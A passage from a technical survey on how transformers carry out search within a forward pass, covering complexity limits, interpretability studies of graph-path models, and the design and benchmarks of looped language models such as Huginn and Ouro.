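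A short search doesn't need to join paths. In a fixed number of layers, a network could consider all 1,024 sequences of five moves at once, work out where each one leads, score the results and pick the best. The limitation is again width, since there are about a million sequences of ten moves and about $10^{18}$ of 30 moves. A forward pass can therefore search broadly only a short way ahead, unless the network finds a way to combine partial plans or ignore most of the candidates.

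The same limits apply to a recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of ticks. A TC0 circuit can reproduce one tick of the DRC, just as it can reproduce a transformer layer, because both mainly add up numbers. A fixed number of ticks therefore also has constant depth, and the same theorem applies as the board grows. Nobody takes this as proof that the DRC cannot search on the boards it was trained for, and the theorem is no better as proof that a transformer cannot.

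Unlike a fixed-depth transformer, the DRC can run for longer on larger boards. A fair comparison either lets both networks run longer as boards grow, with more ticks for the DRC and more loops or written tokens for the transformer, or gives both a fixed amount of time.

Sokoban in general is PSPACE-complete, so a network of constant depth can't solve it at every size. This limit is proven, because TC0 lies inside L and polynomial memory can solve problems that logarithmic memory cannot. With a polynomial number of ticks or written tokens, a network could still solve only problems in P, so it couldn't solve Sokoban at every size unless P equals PSPACE, which is an open question. A proof that P differs from NP would rule that out, but Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a December 3 blog post, describes P versus NP as still open and advises readers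 not to expect AI to settle it soon.

The limits matter most for search on large problems whose steps depend on one another. A language model will probably fail if it has to look hundreds of dependent steps ahead without a shortcut and without writing down intermediate steps. The theorems don't settle whether it can do smaller searches.

### Methods that training may not find

The positive results show that suitable weights exist, usually by writing them out by hand, but not that training would find them. The construction for connectivity also relies on a huge number of padding tokens that ordinary language models don't get.

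In some cases, training does find a shortcut. For the rearrangement task, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that about four layers for every doubling of the list's length are enough, because a transformer can combine neighboring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results the same way until one remains. They also trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million lists and recorded how far into a list each model stayed at least 95% accurate. The best models needed about 4.8 more layers for each doubling, close to the theoretical figure. Adding width was a poor substitute for adding layers, since doubling the width of six-layer models kept them accurate for only about seven more rearrangements.

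The small transformers in He et al. also did more than one step per layer when they had to answer without a chain. Networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers kept track of about the first 8, 30 and 110 rearrangements, respectively. So a model's number of layers is not a reliable upper limit on how many steps of a task it can handle in one pass.

In other cases, a method exists but training doesn't find it. Order matters to some extent in one of He and colleagues' tasks, but the ceiling is still 100%. Without a chain, their models reached only 25% on lists of 128, which is what a model gets if it adds up the part where order is irrelevant and guesses the rest. The researchers also trained models to write down only some of the intermediate results, so that each pass had to combine several rearrangements. These models did no better than guessing. For small groups, depth hardly explains this failure, since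 a four-layer network could keep track of about 30 rearrangements in one pass.

The training signal may explain part of the difference. In both studies, the models that learned a shortcut were given the correct running result at every position in the list, so they could learn short lists first and build on them. A language model seldom gets such detailed feedback on an internal search. Experiments that train transformers to search graphs can test whether they learn to do so anyway.

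## What kind of search do fixed-depth transformers learn?

Researchers train a small transformer to name the next vertex on a path from a start to a goal in a graph, which it receives as a shuffled list of edges. The model has to answer in one forward pass, so any search has to happen within its layers. The method it learns depends on its training graphs and its number of layers.

### Climbing a tree one level per layer

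*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) trained a six-layer model with 1.2 million parameters to find paths in 16-node binary trees. Edges point from parent to child, and each path runs from the root to a goal leaf. After training on 150,000 trees, the model wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. Memorization can't explain this, because there are about $2 \times 10^{20}$ possible trees.

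The root can have two children, and neither child alone indicates which branch leads to the goal. The model avoids this choice by working backward from the goal, since every node has only one parent.

The input represents each edge as two tokens, one for the parent and one for the child. Layer 1 copies the parent's name to the child's token, so one position holds the whole edge. It also copies the goal to the last position, where the model gives its answer. In each later layer, an attention head takes the node most recently copied to the last position, finds the edge where that node is the child, and copies the edge's parent to the last position. Brinkmann and colleagues call these *deduction heads*.

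Suppose the start is 1 and the goal is 9 in this tree:

```
        1
       / \
      2   3
     /   / \
    4   5   6
           / \
          7   8
               \
                9
```

| Layer | Edge the head finds | Path at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 9 |
| 2 | 8→9 | 8, 9 |
| 3 | 6→8 | 6, 8, 9 |
| 4 | 3→6 | 3, 6, 8, 9 |
| 5 | 1→3 | 1, 3, 6, 8, 9 |

The climb has now reached the start, so the next vertex is 3. The head in layer 6 stops acting as a deduction head in cases like this, where no edges are left to climb. One of the six layers does preparation, so the model can climb at most five edges.

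To test this explanation, the researchers replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree in which the same node sat the same number of levels above the goal. If the head only supplies that node, the swap should not hurt performance. The model kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five edges.

The model also solves many trees with longer paths, because it climbs from several nodes at once. It runs the extra climbs at tokens that hold no useful information, such as the separators between edges. Suppose the tree continues below 9 with 10, 11 and 12, and 12 is the goal, seven edges from the start. By layer 4, the last position has climbed from 12 to 9. If a separator started its own climb at 9, it has reached 3 by the same layer. The two paths share node 9, so the model can join them and jump in one layer from 9 to 3, which is one edge from the start.

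These extra climbs begin before the model has read the goal, which comes after the edges. Each separator usually starts from the same node in every tree, so its work is useful only if that node happens to lie on the path. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the separators' activations with those from another tree, the model lost nothing on paths of up to four edges, very little at five, and much more on longer ones. It also has a fallback for long paths: it favors children of the current node that are not leaves. (The researchers trained the model on shuffled edges but analyzed it only on lists that run from the leaves up to the root.)

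Climbing a tree from the goal to the root finds a path without comparing candidates, as dead-end filling does in a maze, because each node has only one parent. A single layer is enough if the model can write out the climb before giving the path from root to goal. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* that training can produce a one-layer model that writes the path from the goal to the root and then reverses it.

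### Merging sets of reachable vertices

Saparov and colleagues used harder graphs in *Transformers struggle to learn to search*. Their graphs have no cycles, but a vertex can have several parents as well as several children, so there are forks in both directions. They measured difficulty by *lookahead*, roughly the number of steps a model has to search before it can tell which first step is right. They trained six-layer models on three kinds of graph with up to 41 vertices:

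- *Naïve* graphs have random edges. Most need a lookahead of only 1 or 2, and more than 6 is extremely rare.
- *Star* graphs have several chains that start at the center, with the goal at the end of one of them.
- *Balanced* graphs have lookaheads spread evenly from 1 to 20. The researchers gave the start other branches at least as long as the one to the goal, then added vertices and edges so that simple clues, such as how many edges a vertex has, would not give the answer away.

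After 883 million examples, the model trained on naïve graphs did poorly at larger lookaheads, even at 5, which sometimes appeared in its training data. The model trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs but worse on naïve ones. The model trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three kinds. Another model, trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads of up to 12, could also handle lookaheads of 13 and 14, but no larger ones.

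The successful models use *path merging*. The token for each vertex stores a set of vertices that can be reached from it. In each layer, a token finds a vertex at the edge of its own set, copies that vertex's set and adds it to its own. On a chain that runs from vertex 1 to vertex 9, the largest possible merges would go like this:

| After layer | Set at vertex 1 | Set at vertex 3 | Set at vertex 5 |
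|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 |
| 2 | 1–3 | 3–5 | 5–7 |
| 3 | 1–5 | 3–7 | 5–9 |
| 4 | 1–9 | 3–9 | 5–9 |

In layer 3, for example, the model adds the set of reachable vertices that vertex 3 held after layer 2 to vertex 1's set. The model can then choose a next vertex whose set includes the goal. The sets may also hold the vertices from which a vertex can be reached. The distance the sets cover can double with each layer, as in the theoretical method of joining paths. But that method needed a separate token for every pair of vertices and every possible midpoint, while the trained model stores a whole set in one token's activations.

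Saparov and colleagues could look for the parts of the model that matter without first guessing the algorithm. For each input, they changed the attention weights one at a time and kept those that noticeably affected the answer or a later weight that mattered. They then altered the vertex names and positions in the input to find what each remaining attention step depended on. This gave a diagram of how information flowed to the answer. They counted an input as explained if an unbroken series of merges carried every vertex on the path to the last position.

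They did this for 2,000 inputs. Path merging explained almost all the examples in the trained models, but the same analysis did not find it in an untrained model. This is good evidence that the merges carry enough information for the answer, though the researchers acknowledge that the models could also be using other methods. Many merges didn't use the largest sets available. The models had more layers than they needed for their training graphs, so they didn't have to double every time. This would explain why the model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 failed at lookaheads not far beyond that.

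### Why larger graphs are hard to learn

The successes did not extend to larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models on increasingly large graphs, with 14 random starting points for each size, and the share of models that reached 99.5% accuracy fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. They then held the graphs at 31 vertices and varied model size. Larger models reached an early plateau sooner, but they needed no less training to get past it. Models with the causal attention and position encoding common in language models had the same trouble.

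A shortage of layers is probably not the main reason search becomes harder to learn as graphs grow. Saparov and colleagues also trained models to write out a *depth-first search*, which follows one branch until it finds the goal or a dead end and then backs up. Three layers were enough for this at every graph size they tested, but it still became harder to learn on larger graphs, and using larger models did not reduce the total computation needed to learn it. All these models were small compared with most language models, and the researchers leave open whether much larger ones would do better.

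The examples have to teach the method as well as require it. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, trained models on star graphs of only one depth at a time. With this kind of training, finding half the route is worthless, since the model still can't tell which first step is right. An eight-layer transformer learned to look three steps ahead but not four, and adding layers didn't help. Fine-tuning took GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B to five steps. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could only give examples in the prompt, reached seven with its written reasoning turned off. (The standard was lenient: a model passed if it did detectably better than guessing.)

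Large models trained on problems with six, seven or eight steps never beat guessing, but models trained on five steps could then solve problems with up to eight. Their layers could carry out the longer search, but training on the longer problems did not produce it. Xu and colleagues argue that Saparov and colleagues' models got further because they trained on a mix of short and long problems, so they could learn one step and then extend it.

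Problems that are too hard can also teach the wrong method. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, analyzed a simplified transformer that receives the whole graph as a table and has to say which pairs of vertices are connected. Its attention layers have the form

$$\text{Attn}(h) = \tfrac{1}{n}\,\text{ReLU}(hWh^\top)\,h.$$

The activations $h$ appear three times in this product, so if $h$ covers paths of up to $r$ edges, the output can cover paths of up to $3r$. With $L$ layers, the limit is $3^L$ edges. Ye and colleagues prove that this limit is exact if no weight is negative.

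A standard two-layer transformer reached the same limit of nine edges in their experiments. One trained on random graphs with 20 vertices was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. But its accuracy was close to zero on graphs made of two separate chains of ten vertices, although no path in these graphs is longer than nine edges. Their analysis suggests that it had learned to treat two vertices as connected if both had many edges. Training on graphs with paths longer than nine edges encourages this shortcut, because no correct method available to the model can connect their most distant vertices. When the researchers removed those graphs, the model learned a method that also worked on the chains. A simplified model failed on longer paths when they also removed graphs at the limit.

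This shows that a transformer can fail at a search its layers could perform, simply because of which graphs it was trained on. It doesn't explain the failures of Saparov and colleagues' models, whose eight layers were more than enough to search graphs with a few dozen vertices.

### How much further could each layer look?

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove how far a transformer could look ahead while writing out a depth-first search. Before each move, their model checks which unvisited children of the current vertex can reach the goal within a fixed number of steps. It moves to one of those if it can, and otherwise continues the ordinary search. For every $k \ge 3$, they construct a model with $k$ layers and a horizon of

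$$1 + 2^{k-3} \text{ steps.}$$

The first layer assembles the edges, and the second collects each vertex's neighbors. Each of the next $k-3$ layers doubles the distance covered, and the last layer chooses the move. The extra 1 counts the step to the child.

| Layers | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in steps | 2 | 3 | 9 | 33 | 513 | 131,073 |

These figures describe models with hand-written weights. They assume that tokens can attend to later tokens, which they can't do in language models, and that the activation width grows in proportion to the number of vertices. The check only tests whether a child is close enough to the goal, so the model may take a longer route than necessary.

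Ma and Sojoudi's theorem about learning covers a much simpler model, with two layers and no look-ahead. One attention head in the second layer favors unvisited children, and another favors, more weakly, the vertex to back up to. The model therefore backs up only when no unvisited child remains. They prove that training strengthens both heads at the right rates, until the model makes correct moves on every directed graph with the same number of vertices. In an experiment with 16 vertices, the trained model eventually got all 64,325 test positions right.

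The proof fixes the first layer and much of the second by hand, starts the remaining weights close to zero in a particular pattern, and assumes idealized gradual training. The training examples all show the same search on a single graph, with the vertices relabeled in every possible way. These conditions are far more favorable than those in which Saparov and colleagues' models struggled to learn depth-first search. The theorem covers search carried out in the written text rather than within a single pass, so it doesn't establish whether training would find the doubling layers.

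### Shortest paths from coordinates

A transformer can also find the right path without tracing it. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer models to write the shortest path between two vertices in connected, undirected graphs of up to ten vertices, with cycles allowed. One model solved 99.42% of test cases, all on graphs it had not seen before.

In the first layer, the model gives each edge a set of coordinates, so that edges close together in the graph have similar coordinates. In the second layer, some attention heads pick out the edges at the current vertex, and others pick out the edges at the goal. The model seems to choose whichever edge at the current vertex has coordinates nearest to those of any edge at the goal.

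The coordinates resemble ones from *spectral graph theory*. Mathematicians can turn a graph into its *line graph*, in which each edge becomes a point and two points are linked if their edges share a vertex. If $A$ is the table of links and $D$ lists how many links each point has, the matrix

$$D^{-1/2}(D-A)D^{-1/2}$$

has *eigenvectors*, and the first few of these supply coordinates that place well-connected points together. Distances between the model's edges had a correlation of 0.92 with distances in these coordinates. When Cohen and colleagues programmed the method directly, without a neural network, it solved 99.32% of the test cases.

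They also predicted that a model whose activations have fewer than 45 dimensions would not have room for the coordinates, because a graph with ten vertices can have up to 45 edges. A model with 32 dimensions failed, while one with 64 succeeded. The 32-dimension model could learn if no graph had more than 25 edges. These results fit the explanation, but they would also fit any other method that has to store each edge separately. The researchers didn't edit the coordinates to see whether the path changed, so the evidence is weaker than for the tree climber.

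They found no sign of step-by-step search. During training, the model first learned paths of one edge, and then it improved on all longer paths at the same time. A model that extended paths one layer at a time would more likely have learned short paths before long ones.

Coordinates play a similar role in Roy and Saparov's (2025) *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, where a model learns the graph during training instead of reading it in the prompt. Each edge in their grid graphs increases a single coordinate. A path leads from (2, 1) to (4, 3) because neither coordinate falls, but none leads from (2, 1) to (1, 5) because the first coordinate would have to fall. A model that has learned the coordinates can therefore tell whether a path exists by subtracting them, however long the path is. Small transformers learned these grids well, particularly grids with few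 dimensions, and larger models did better. Transformers struggled with graphs made of many separate chains, which don't fit into a few coordinates in this way, and increasing model size helped much less on these graphs.

### Layers compared with ticks

| Model | What one layer adds | What limits its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban agent, DRC(3,3) | About one square at each end of a path | Fading activations; more ticks extend shorter paths |
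| Brinkmann and colleagues' tree model | One edge, or a whole stretch when paths merge | Five layers of climbing, plus useful stretches from other tokens |
| Saparov and colleagues' graph model | Up to double the reach | Number of layers, and merges smaller than possible |
| Cohen and colleagues' shortest-path model | No growing path | How many edges its coordinates can hold |

Path merging is the closest to the kind of search found in the Sokoban agent. The model works out where each possible first step can lead and chooses one that leads to the goal. However, it has no evident preference between routes that reach the goal. When a training graph had several such routes, the researchers who trained the model picked one at random as the correct answer. The shortest-path model does prefer some steps to others, but it scores each step by its coordinates without working out what comes after it.

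The tree and graph models do repeat a step, with a separate copy in each layer. The tree model learned deduction heads in five consecutive layers, just as each layer of the Sokoban agent learned its own kernels for extending a plan. These separate copies weaken both the transfer argument's assumption that search depends on reapplying the same weights and the objection that learning the same step several times would be too wasteful. However, these small transformers, like the Sokoban agents, had only one task to learn.

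Merging also changes what the model has to store. The Sokoban agent builds particular routes, and when one hits a wall, it has to erase it and try another. In path merging, every vertex keeps its whole set, so nothing has to be erased at a dead end. The sets take up much more space, but they let a few layers cover a distance that would take the Sokoban agent many ticks. However, the agent can continue an unfinished path at the next tick or move, while a transformer that runs out of layers has to output a guess, or write a token and start another pass.

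The method that worked on the Sokoban agent, reading a plan from each square after every tick, would give mixed results here. A researcher could train a separate probe for each layer of the tree model and see the path grow one node at a time, but only at the last position. Probes at the nodes' own tokens would miss this, as well as the stretches of path stored at separators. Many of those stretches aren't part of any plan, because the model built them before it had the goal. In the graph model, it would be better to train the probe to predict which nodes can be reached from a given node than whether the path will pass through it. In the shortest-path model, a probe might predict later steps from the coordinates, which would wrongly suggest that the model had planned them.

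Edits would also be harder to interpret, since changing the path at the last position leaves the stretches of it at other tokens in place. Reading the weights takes more work too when every layer has its own. Brinkmann and colleagues could trace the heads in the first two layers this way, but the feedforward networks made later layers too hard to read, so they relied on swapping activations there. Saparov and colleagues' method doesn't require a guess about where the plan is, but it takes a lot of computation. A six-layer model reading 128 tokens has $6 \times 128^2 = 98{,}304$ attention weights to test for each input, even before the researchers change the names and positions. That is manageable for small models, but a language model has far more layers and heads, and the number of attention weights grows with the square of the text's length. There may well be something to find, since Jenner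 and colleagues have reported evidence of look-ahead in a chess-playing transformer.

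## How do looped transformers work, and what does looping add?

A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times on the same tokens before it predicts the next token. In 2018, soon after the transformer appeared, Dehghani and colleagues introduced the Universal Transformer, which repeats one learned step instead of stacking distinct layers. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) explains that the Universal Transformer can also stop after a different number of repeats at each position in the text. According to *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), researchers later reused layers mainly to make models smaller and lost interest as models grew. Interest has since returned, partly because looping can save memory and partly because extra loops might let a model reason without writing its reasoning down.

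In theory, enough loops let a transformer solve problems that a fixed number of layers probably cannot. But the model may not learn to use the loops in training, and results from looped language models are mixed so far.

### A prelude, a core and a coda

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, divided a transformer's layers into three groups. The *prelude* $P$ turns the tokens $x$ into a representation $e$. The *core* $R$ is the part that loops. The *coda* $C$ turns the final state into probabilities $p$ for the next token. With $r$ loops, the model computes

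$$e = P(x), \qquad s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \;\text{ for } i = 1,\dots,r, \qquad p = C(s_r).$$

The starting state $s_0$ is random noise, which encourages the model to reach the same result wherever it begins. In each loop, a small matrix merges the current state with $e$, and the core's layers process the result. Feeding $e$ back in every time is the *recall* that Bansal and colleagues added to their maze networks. Geiping and colleagues compare recall to gradient descent, which moves toward a function's minimum in small steps and uses the function to compute each one.

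Their model, Huginn, has two layers in the prelude, four in the core and two in the coda. It usually runs 32 loops, so a token passes through

$$2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132 \text{ layers,}$$

although the model stores only eight distinct ones.

### Huginn

Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 800 billion tokens, a large share of them code and mathematics. Each training step used a random number of loops, 32 on average and occasionally far more. To save memory, the core's weights were updated using gradients from only the last eight loops.

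The first two attempts failed. In one, every loop made the tokens' states more alike, until the model had the same state at every token. In the other, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so it predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one. The third attempt succeeded after changes that included lowering the learning rate and rearranging the steps that rescale activations.

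Geiping and colleagues also trained a twin of Huginn that runs the core only once. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on school science questions (ARC-Easy), sentence completion (HellaSwag), science facts (SciQ) and grade-school math problems (GSM8K, scored by the more lenient of two rules).

| | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | SciQ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin without loops, 180 billion tokens | 46.4 | 37.3 | 73.2 | 2.2 |
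| Huginn, 180 billion tokens, 32 loops | 53.6 | 48.8 | 80.6 | 10.2 |
| Huginn, 800 billion tokens, 1 loop | 34.9 | 29.3 | 47.1 | 0.0 |
| Huginn, 800 billion tokens, 32 loops | 69.9 | 65.2 | 93.5 | 42.1 |

The last two rows make looping look more valuable than it is. With a single loop, Huginn does much worse than its twin, probably because it learned to spread its work over many loops. The twin is a better baseline, but it applies only eight layers to each token, while Huginn applies 132. The twin's lower scores show that more computation helps, but we can't tell from them whether 132 distinct layers would have done as well. Training Huginn took roughly as much computation as training an ordinary transformer with 32 billion parameters.

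The gains from extra loops shrink quickly. At four increasing loop counts, the highest being 32, accuracy on ARC-Easy was 49.1%, 65.1%, 69.5% and 69.9%. The number of useful loops depends on the input. On a harder set of science questions, Huginn stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when given only the question, after about 20 when the prompt included one solved example, and after about 32 with 25 to 50 examples.

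Even within that range, more loops don't help every token. Yu, So and Park (2026) found in *LoopCD* that Huginn became confident too early on 10–15% of the tokens in its written solutions, then partly reversed itself in later loops. Replacing these tokens at random ruined more correct solutions than replacing others did.

### Ouro

Zhu and colleagues used a simpler design for their two Ouro models. Each loops its entire stack of layers four times, with no prelude or coda, and the input enters only at the start. The smaller model has 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers, so it applies 96 layers to each token. The larger has 2.6 billion parameters and 48 layers, so it applies 192. Both were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many as Huginn.

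The researchers began training Ouro with eight loops but cut the number to four because the error kept jumping. They later tested the finished models with one to eight loops. MMLU is a collection of exam questions. The other two tests are competition mathematics, which a "Thinking" version of the larger model worked through in writing.

| Loops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
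| Ouro 1.4B, MMLU | 41.2 | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 39.3 |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking, AIME 2024 | 3.0 | 52.0 | 70.3 | 64.7 | 57.0 | 56.3 | 39.0 |

Performance peaks at three or four loops. Beyond that, the multiple-choice scores fall slowly and the mathematics scores fall steeply. This may be because the mathematics problems need long written solutions, which give small errors more chances to lead to a wrong answer.

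Ouro also has an *exit gate*, which estimates after each loop whether to stop. In a separate stage, the researchers trained the gate to continue only if another loop would noticeably reduce the prediction error. On MMLU, the smaller model then reached about 66% with 2.5 loops on average, close to its score with all four. The gate saves computation on easy tokens but can't give a hard token more than the four loops the model was trained for.

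The smaller Ouro model does about as well on many tests as Qwen3-4B, an ordinary transformer with nearly three times as many parameters. It scores 78.9% on GSM8K, compared with 72.9% for Qwen3-4B, and 67.4% on MMLU, compared with 73.2%. But four loops through 1.4 billion parameters take roughly as much computation as one pass through 5.6 billion, and the two models were trained on different data. Researchers have to compare models that are otherwise identical to find out what looping contributes.

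### Better reasoning, but little extra knowledge

In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) looped a block of $k$ layers $L$ times and compared it with two ordinary transformers. One had $k$ layers, and so the same number of parameters as the looped model. The other had $kL$ distinct layers, and so did the same amount of computation.

They began with small models that had to answer without writing intermediate steps. One task was to add up to 32 three-digit numbers. In another, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a letter in a sequence, move to the letter after it, and repeat this 16 or 32 times. The third consisted of chains of simple equations. With $k = 1$, the results were:

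| Accuracy | 1 layer | 1 layer, looped | Same depth, distinct layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers (12 layers deep) | 0.0% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 32 jumps through a sequence (6 layers deep) | 49.0% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Chains of equations (8 layers deep) | 24.5% | 73.2% | 73.2% |

These tasks need depth but hardly any parameters, since one layer can learn a step that works every time.

Predicting text also requires knowledge, and looping adds no parameters to store it in. Zhu and colleagues measured this by training small models to memorize invented biographies. The models stored about two bits per parameter, with or without four loops. But looping helped a great deal on nested arithmetic problems, where three layers looped four times solved 92.2% of the longest expressions, while twelve distinct layers solved 34.8% with the same amount of training. The twelve-layer model could carry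 out the same computation if its layers repeated the looped model's weights, so looping must have made the method easier to learn.

Saunshi and colleagues found the same division in looped language models that used as much computation as an ordinary 24-layer model with a billion parameters. The looped models were worse at predicting text and recalling facts, but they nearly matched the ordinary model on reasoning tasks and sometimes beat it. The researchers also trained ordinary transformers with a penalty that made their layers more alike. These models gained some of the same advantage in reasoning without getting worse at predicting text, so a fixed-depth transformer can get part of the benefit of weight sharing without looping.

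Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured the division in a larger comparison, *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, which trained models on the same 336 billion tokens. The first three models in the table each store 28 layers and about 730 million parameters, and the last stores 112 layers and 2.9 billion parameters. TriviaQA tests general knowledge.

| | Layers applied | TriviaQA | MMLU | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
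|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 28 layers | 28 | 25.2 | 39.9 | 12.8 | 29.1 |
| Whole stack looped 4 times, as in Ouro | 112 | 28.5 | 46.3 | 20.8 | 55.0 |
| Core of 12 layers looped 8 times, with prelude and coda | 112 | 28.6 | 47.3 | 32.8 | 62.0 |
| Ordinary, 112 layers | 112 | 38.8 | 54.9 | 47.6 | 64.2 |

On GSM8K, the model with a looped core closes 94% of the gap between the two ordinary models, but on TriviaQA it closes only 25%. It closes 57% on the harder problems of MATH-500, so looping doesn't replace distinct layers for all mathematics.

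Huang and colleagues then changed other parts of the design one at a time. Feeding the prelude's output into every loop improved scores on code and on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, but lowered both mathematics scores by a few points. Using a random starting state did not consistently help. They trained each model only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

They also tried loops in a *mixture of experts*, where each layer contains many small feedforward networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. This lets a looped model store more knowledge without using more computation. Their looped model stored 8 billion parameters and the ordinary one 32 billion. The looped model scored higher on GSM8K, 83.6% to 80.8%, and the same on MATH-500, but still scored lower on TriviaQA, 51.0% to 59.0%. It also sent tokens to different experts in different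 loops. When the researchers forced later loops to reuse the experts from the first, accuracy fell on all six tests. So the loops in such a model share a pool of weights but don't all carry out the same step.

### Adding loops to a finished model

Training a looped model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) converted pretrained transformers into looped models in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*. This is possible because a transformer's layers all read from and write to the same residual stream, so a later layer's output can serve as input to an earlier one. Of TinyLlama's 22 layers, they used the first four as the prelude, removed the next six, and used the following eight as the core and the last four as the coda.

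Altering the model's structure damaged the model, and training on 26 billion tokens of web text repaired the damage. The researchers then trained it on another 26 billion tokens of web text, general instructions and mathematics, using four loops on average. For comparison, they gave the original TinyLlama the same additional training.

| | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted, 1 loop | 36.2 | 26.5 | 9.7 |
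| Converted, 32 loops | 44.8 | 51.2 | 14.2 |
| Original with the same training | 44.4 | 45.2 | 12.8 |

The converted model gained six points on GSM8K with about 73% of the original's parameters, but at 32 loops it applied 264 layers to each token, twelve times as many as the original. In a fairer test, with equal training computation, the converted versions of TinyLlama, OLMo and Llama also did better at mathematics. Starting training with few loops and gradually raising the number saved more computation.

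Unlike Ouro's, the converted model's performance did not degrade badly when it ran eight times as many loops as it had averaged in training. This may be because it trained with a varying number of loops and received the input again in each one, as the better maze networks did. But McLeish and colleagues still list it as an unsolved problem to build models that use more loops to solve harder problems than any they trained on.

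### Why loops are unstable

The trouble that Huginn and Ouro had in training has a fairly simple cause. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, write one loop as

$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B e + \bar{R}(h_t, e),$$

where $h_t$ is the state after $t$ loops, $A$ and $B$ are learned matrices, and $\bar{R}$ stands for everything the transformer layers add. The loop multiplies the state by $A$ every time. If $A$ enlarges some part of the state by 10%, that part grows about 21-fold over 32 loops. In models of Huginn's type, the training runs that failed had learned an $A$ that let the state grow or at least never shrink. The runs that succeeded had learned one that shrinks it.

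Parcae only allows values of $A$ that shrink the state. It trained successfully at learning rates up to five times the unmodified design's maximum. Bear and colleagues had used a similar remedy for maze networks, but they limited the whole step. Parcae limits only the part that $A$ controls, so it doesn't guarantee that the loop settles into one final state.

*Attractor models* avoid running the loop a set number of times. In the version that Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) describe in *Solve the Loop*, an ordinary transformer makes a first guess $y_0$. A smaller network $T$ then refines it until further refinement changes almost nothing, which means that it has found a $y^*$ with

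$$y^* = T(y^*, y_0).$$

Training computes its corrections at this end point and doesn't have to store every loop, so memory use stays the same however many loops the model needs. A model with 770 million parameters did better than an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion parameters trained on twice as much text.

During training, the first guess moved closer to the final answer. By the end, the refinement step could be removed with little loss, because the ordinary layers had learned to produce almost directly what the loop had been computing. This matters for the transfer argument because the loop helped in training but was largely unnecessary in the finished model.

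### What one more loop is worth

Looping saves memory but not computation, since running a layer twice costs as much as running two layers once. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured how much a model loses by repeating old layers instead of adding new ones. They trained 116 models that all applied 20 layers per token, with a core that ran once, twice, four times or eight times. They then fitted the prediction error $L$ to the formula

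$$L = E + A\,(N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}})^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta},$$

where $N_{\text{once}}$ counts the parameters outside the loop, $N_{\text{rec}}$ those inside it, $r$ is the number of loops and $D$ the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants. If $\varphi$ were 1, repeating a layer would be as good as adding a new one, and if it were 0, repeats would add nothing. The best fit was 0.46.

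The model with four loops, for example, had four layers outside the core and four inside, so it ran $4 + 4 \times 4 = 20$ layers. Each core layer was equivalent to $4^{0.46} \approx 1.9$ ordinary layers, so the model predicted text about as well as an ordinary one with $4 + 4 \times 1.9 \approx 11.6$ layers. A looped model with 410 million parameters matched an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary one with a billion.

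$\varphi$ depends on the design. It fell to 0.38 when the researchers computed corrections from only the later loops, a shortcut that Huginn also uses. It rose to 0.65 when two parallel residual streams carried information between loops. The formula describes how well the models predict ordinary text. On math problems and simple reasoning tasks, these small models showed no consistent differences, so the exponent doesn't contradict the reasoning advantages other researchers found.

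Looping looked better in the experiments by Prairie and colleagues, who kept the number of parameters fixed and spent extra computation either on more loops or on more training text. On a set of standard tasks, more text gave slightly better scores at the smallest budget, but at the largest, ten loops scored 16.2 and one loop scored 15.0. The best number of loops grew roughly as the 0.4 power of the budget, so ten times the computation would justify about 2.5 times as many loops. Looping is therefore a good use of computation when memory limits a model's size, but a poorer one when there is room for more layers. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) combines both kinds of result in one formula that also covers mixtures of experts.

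After training, extra loops soon stop helping. In Parcae, the error after $T$ loops closely follows

$$L(T) = L_\infty + Z e^{-zT},$$

with constants $Z$ and $z$, and it levels off near the average number of loops used in training.

### How close these models come to the Sokoban agent

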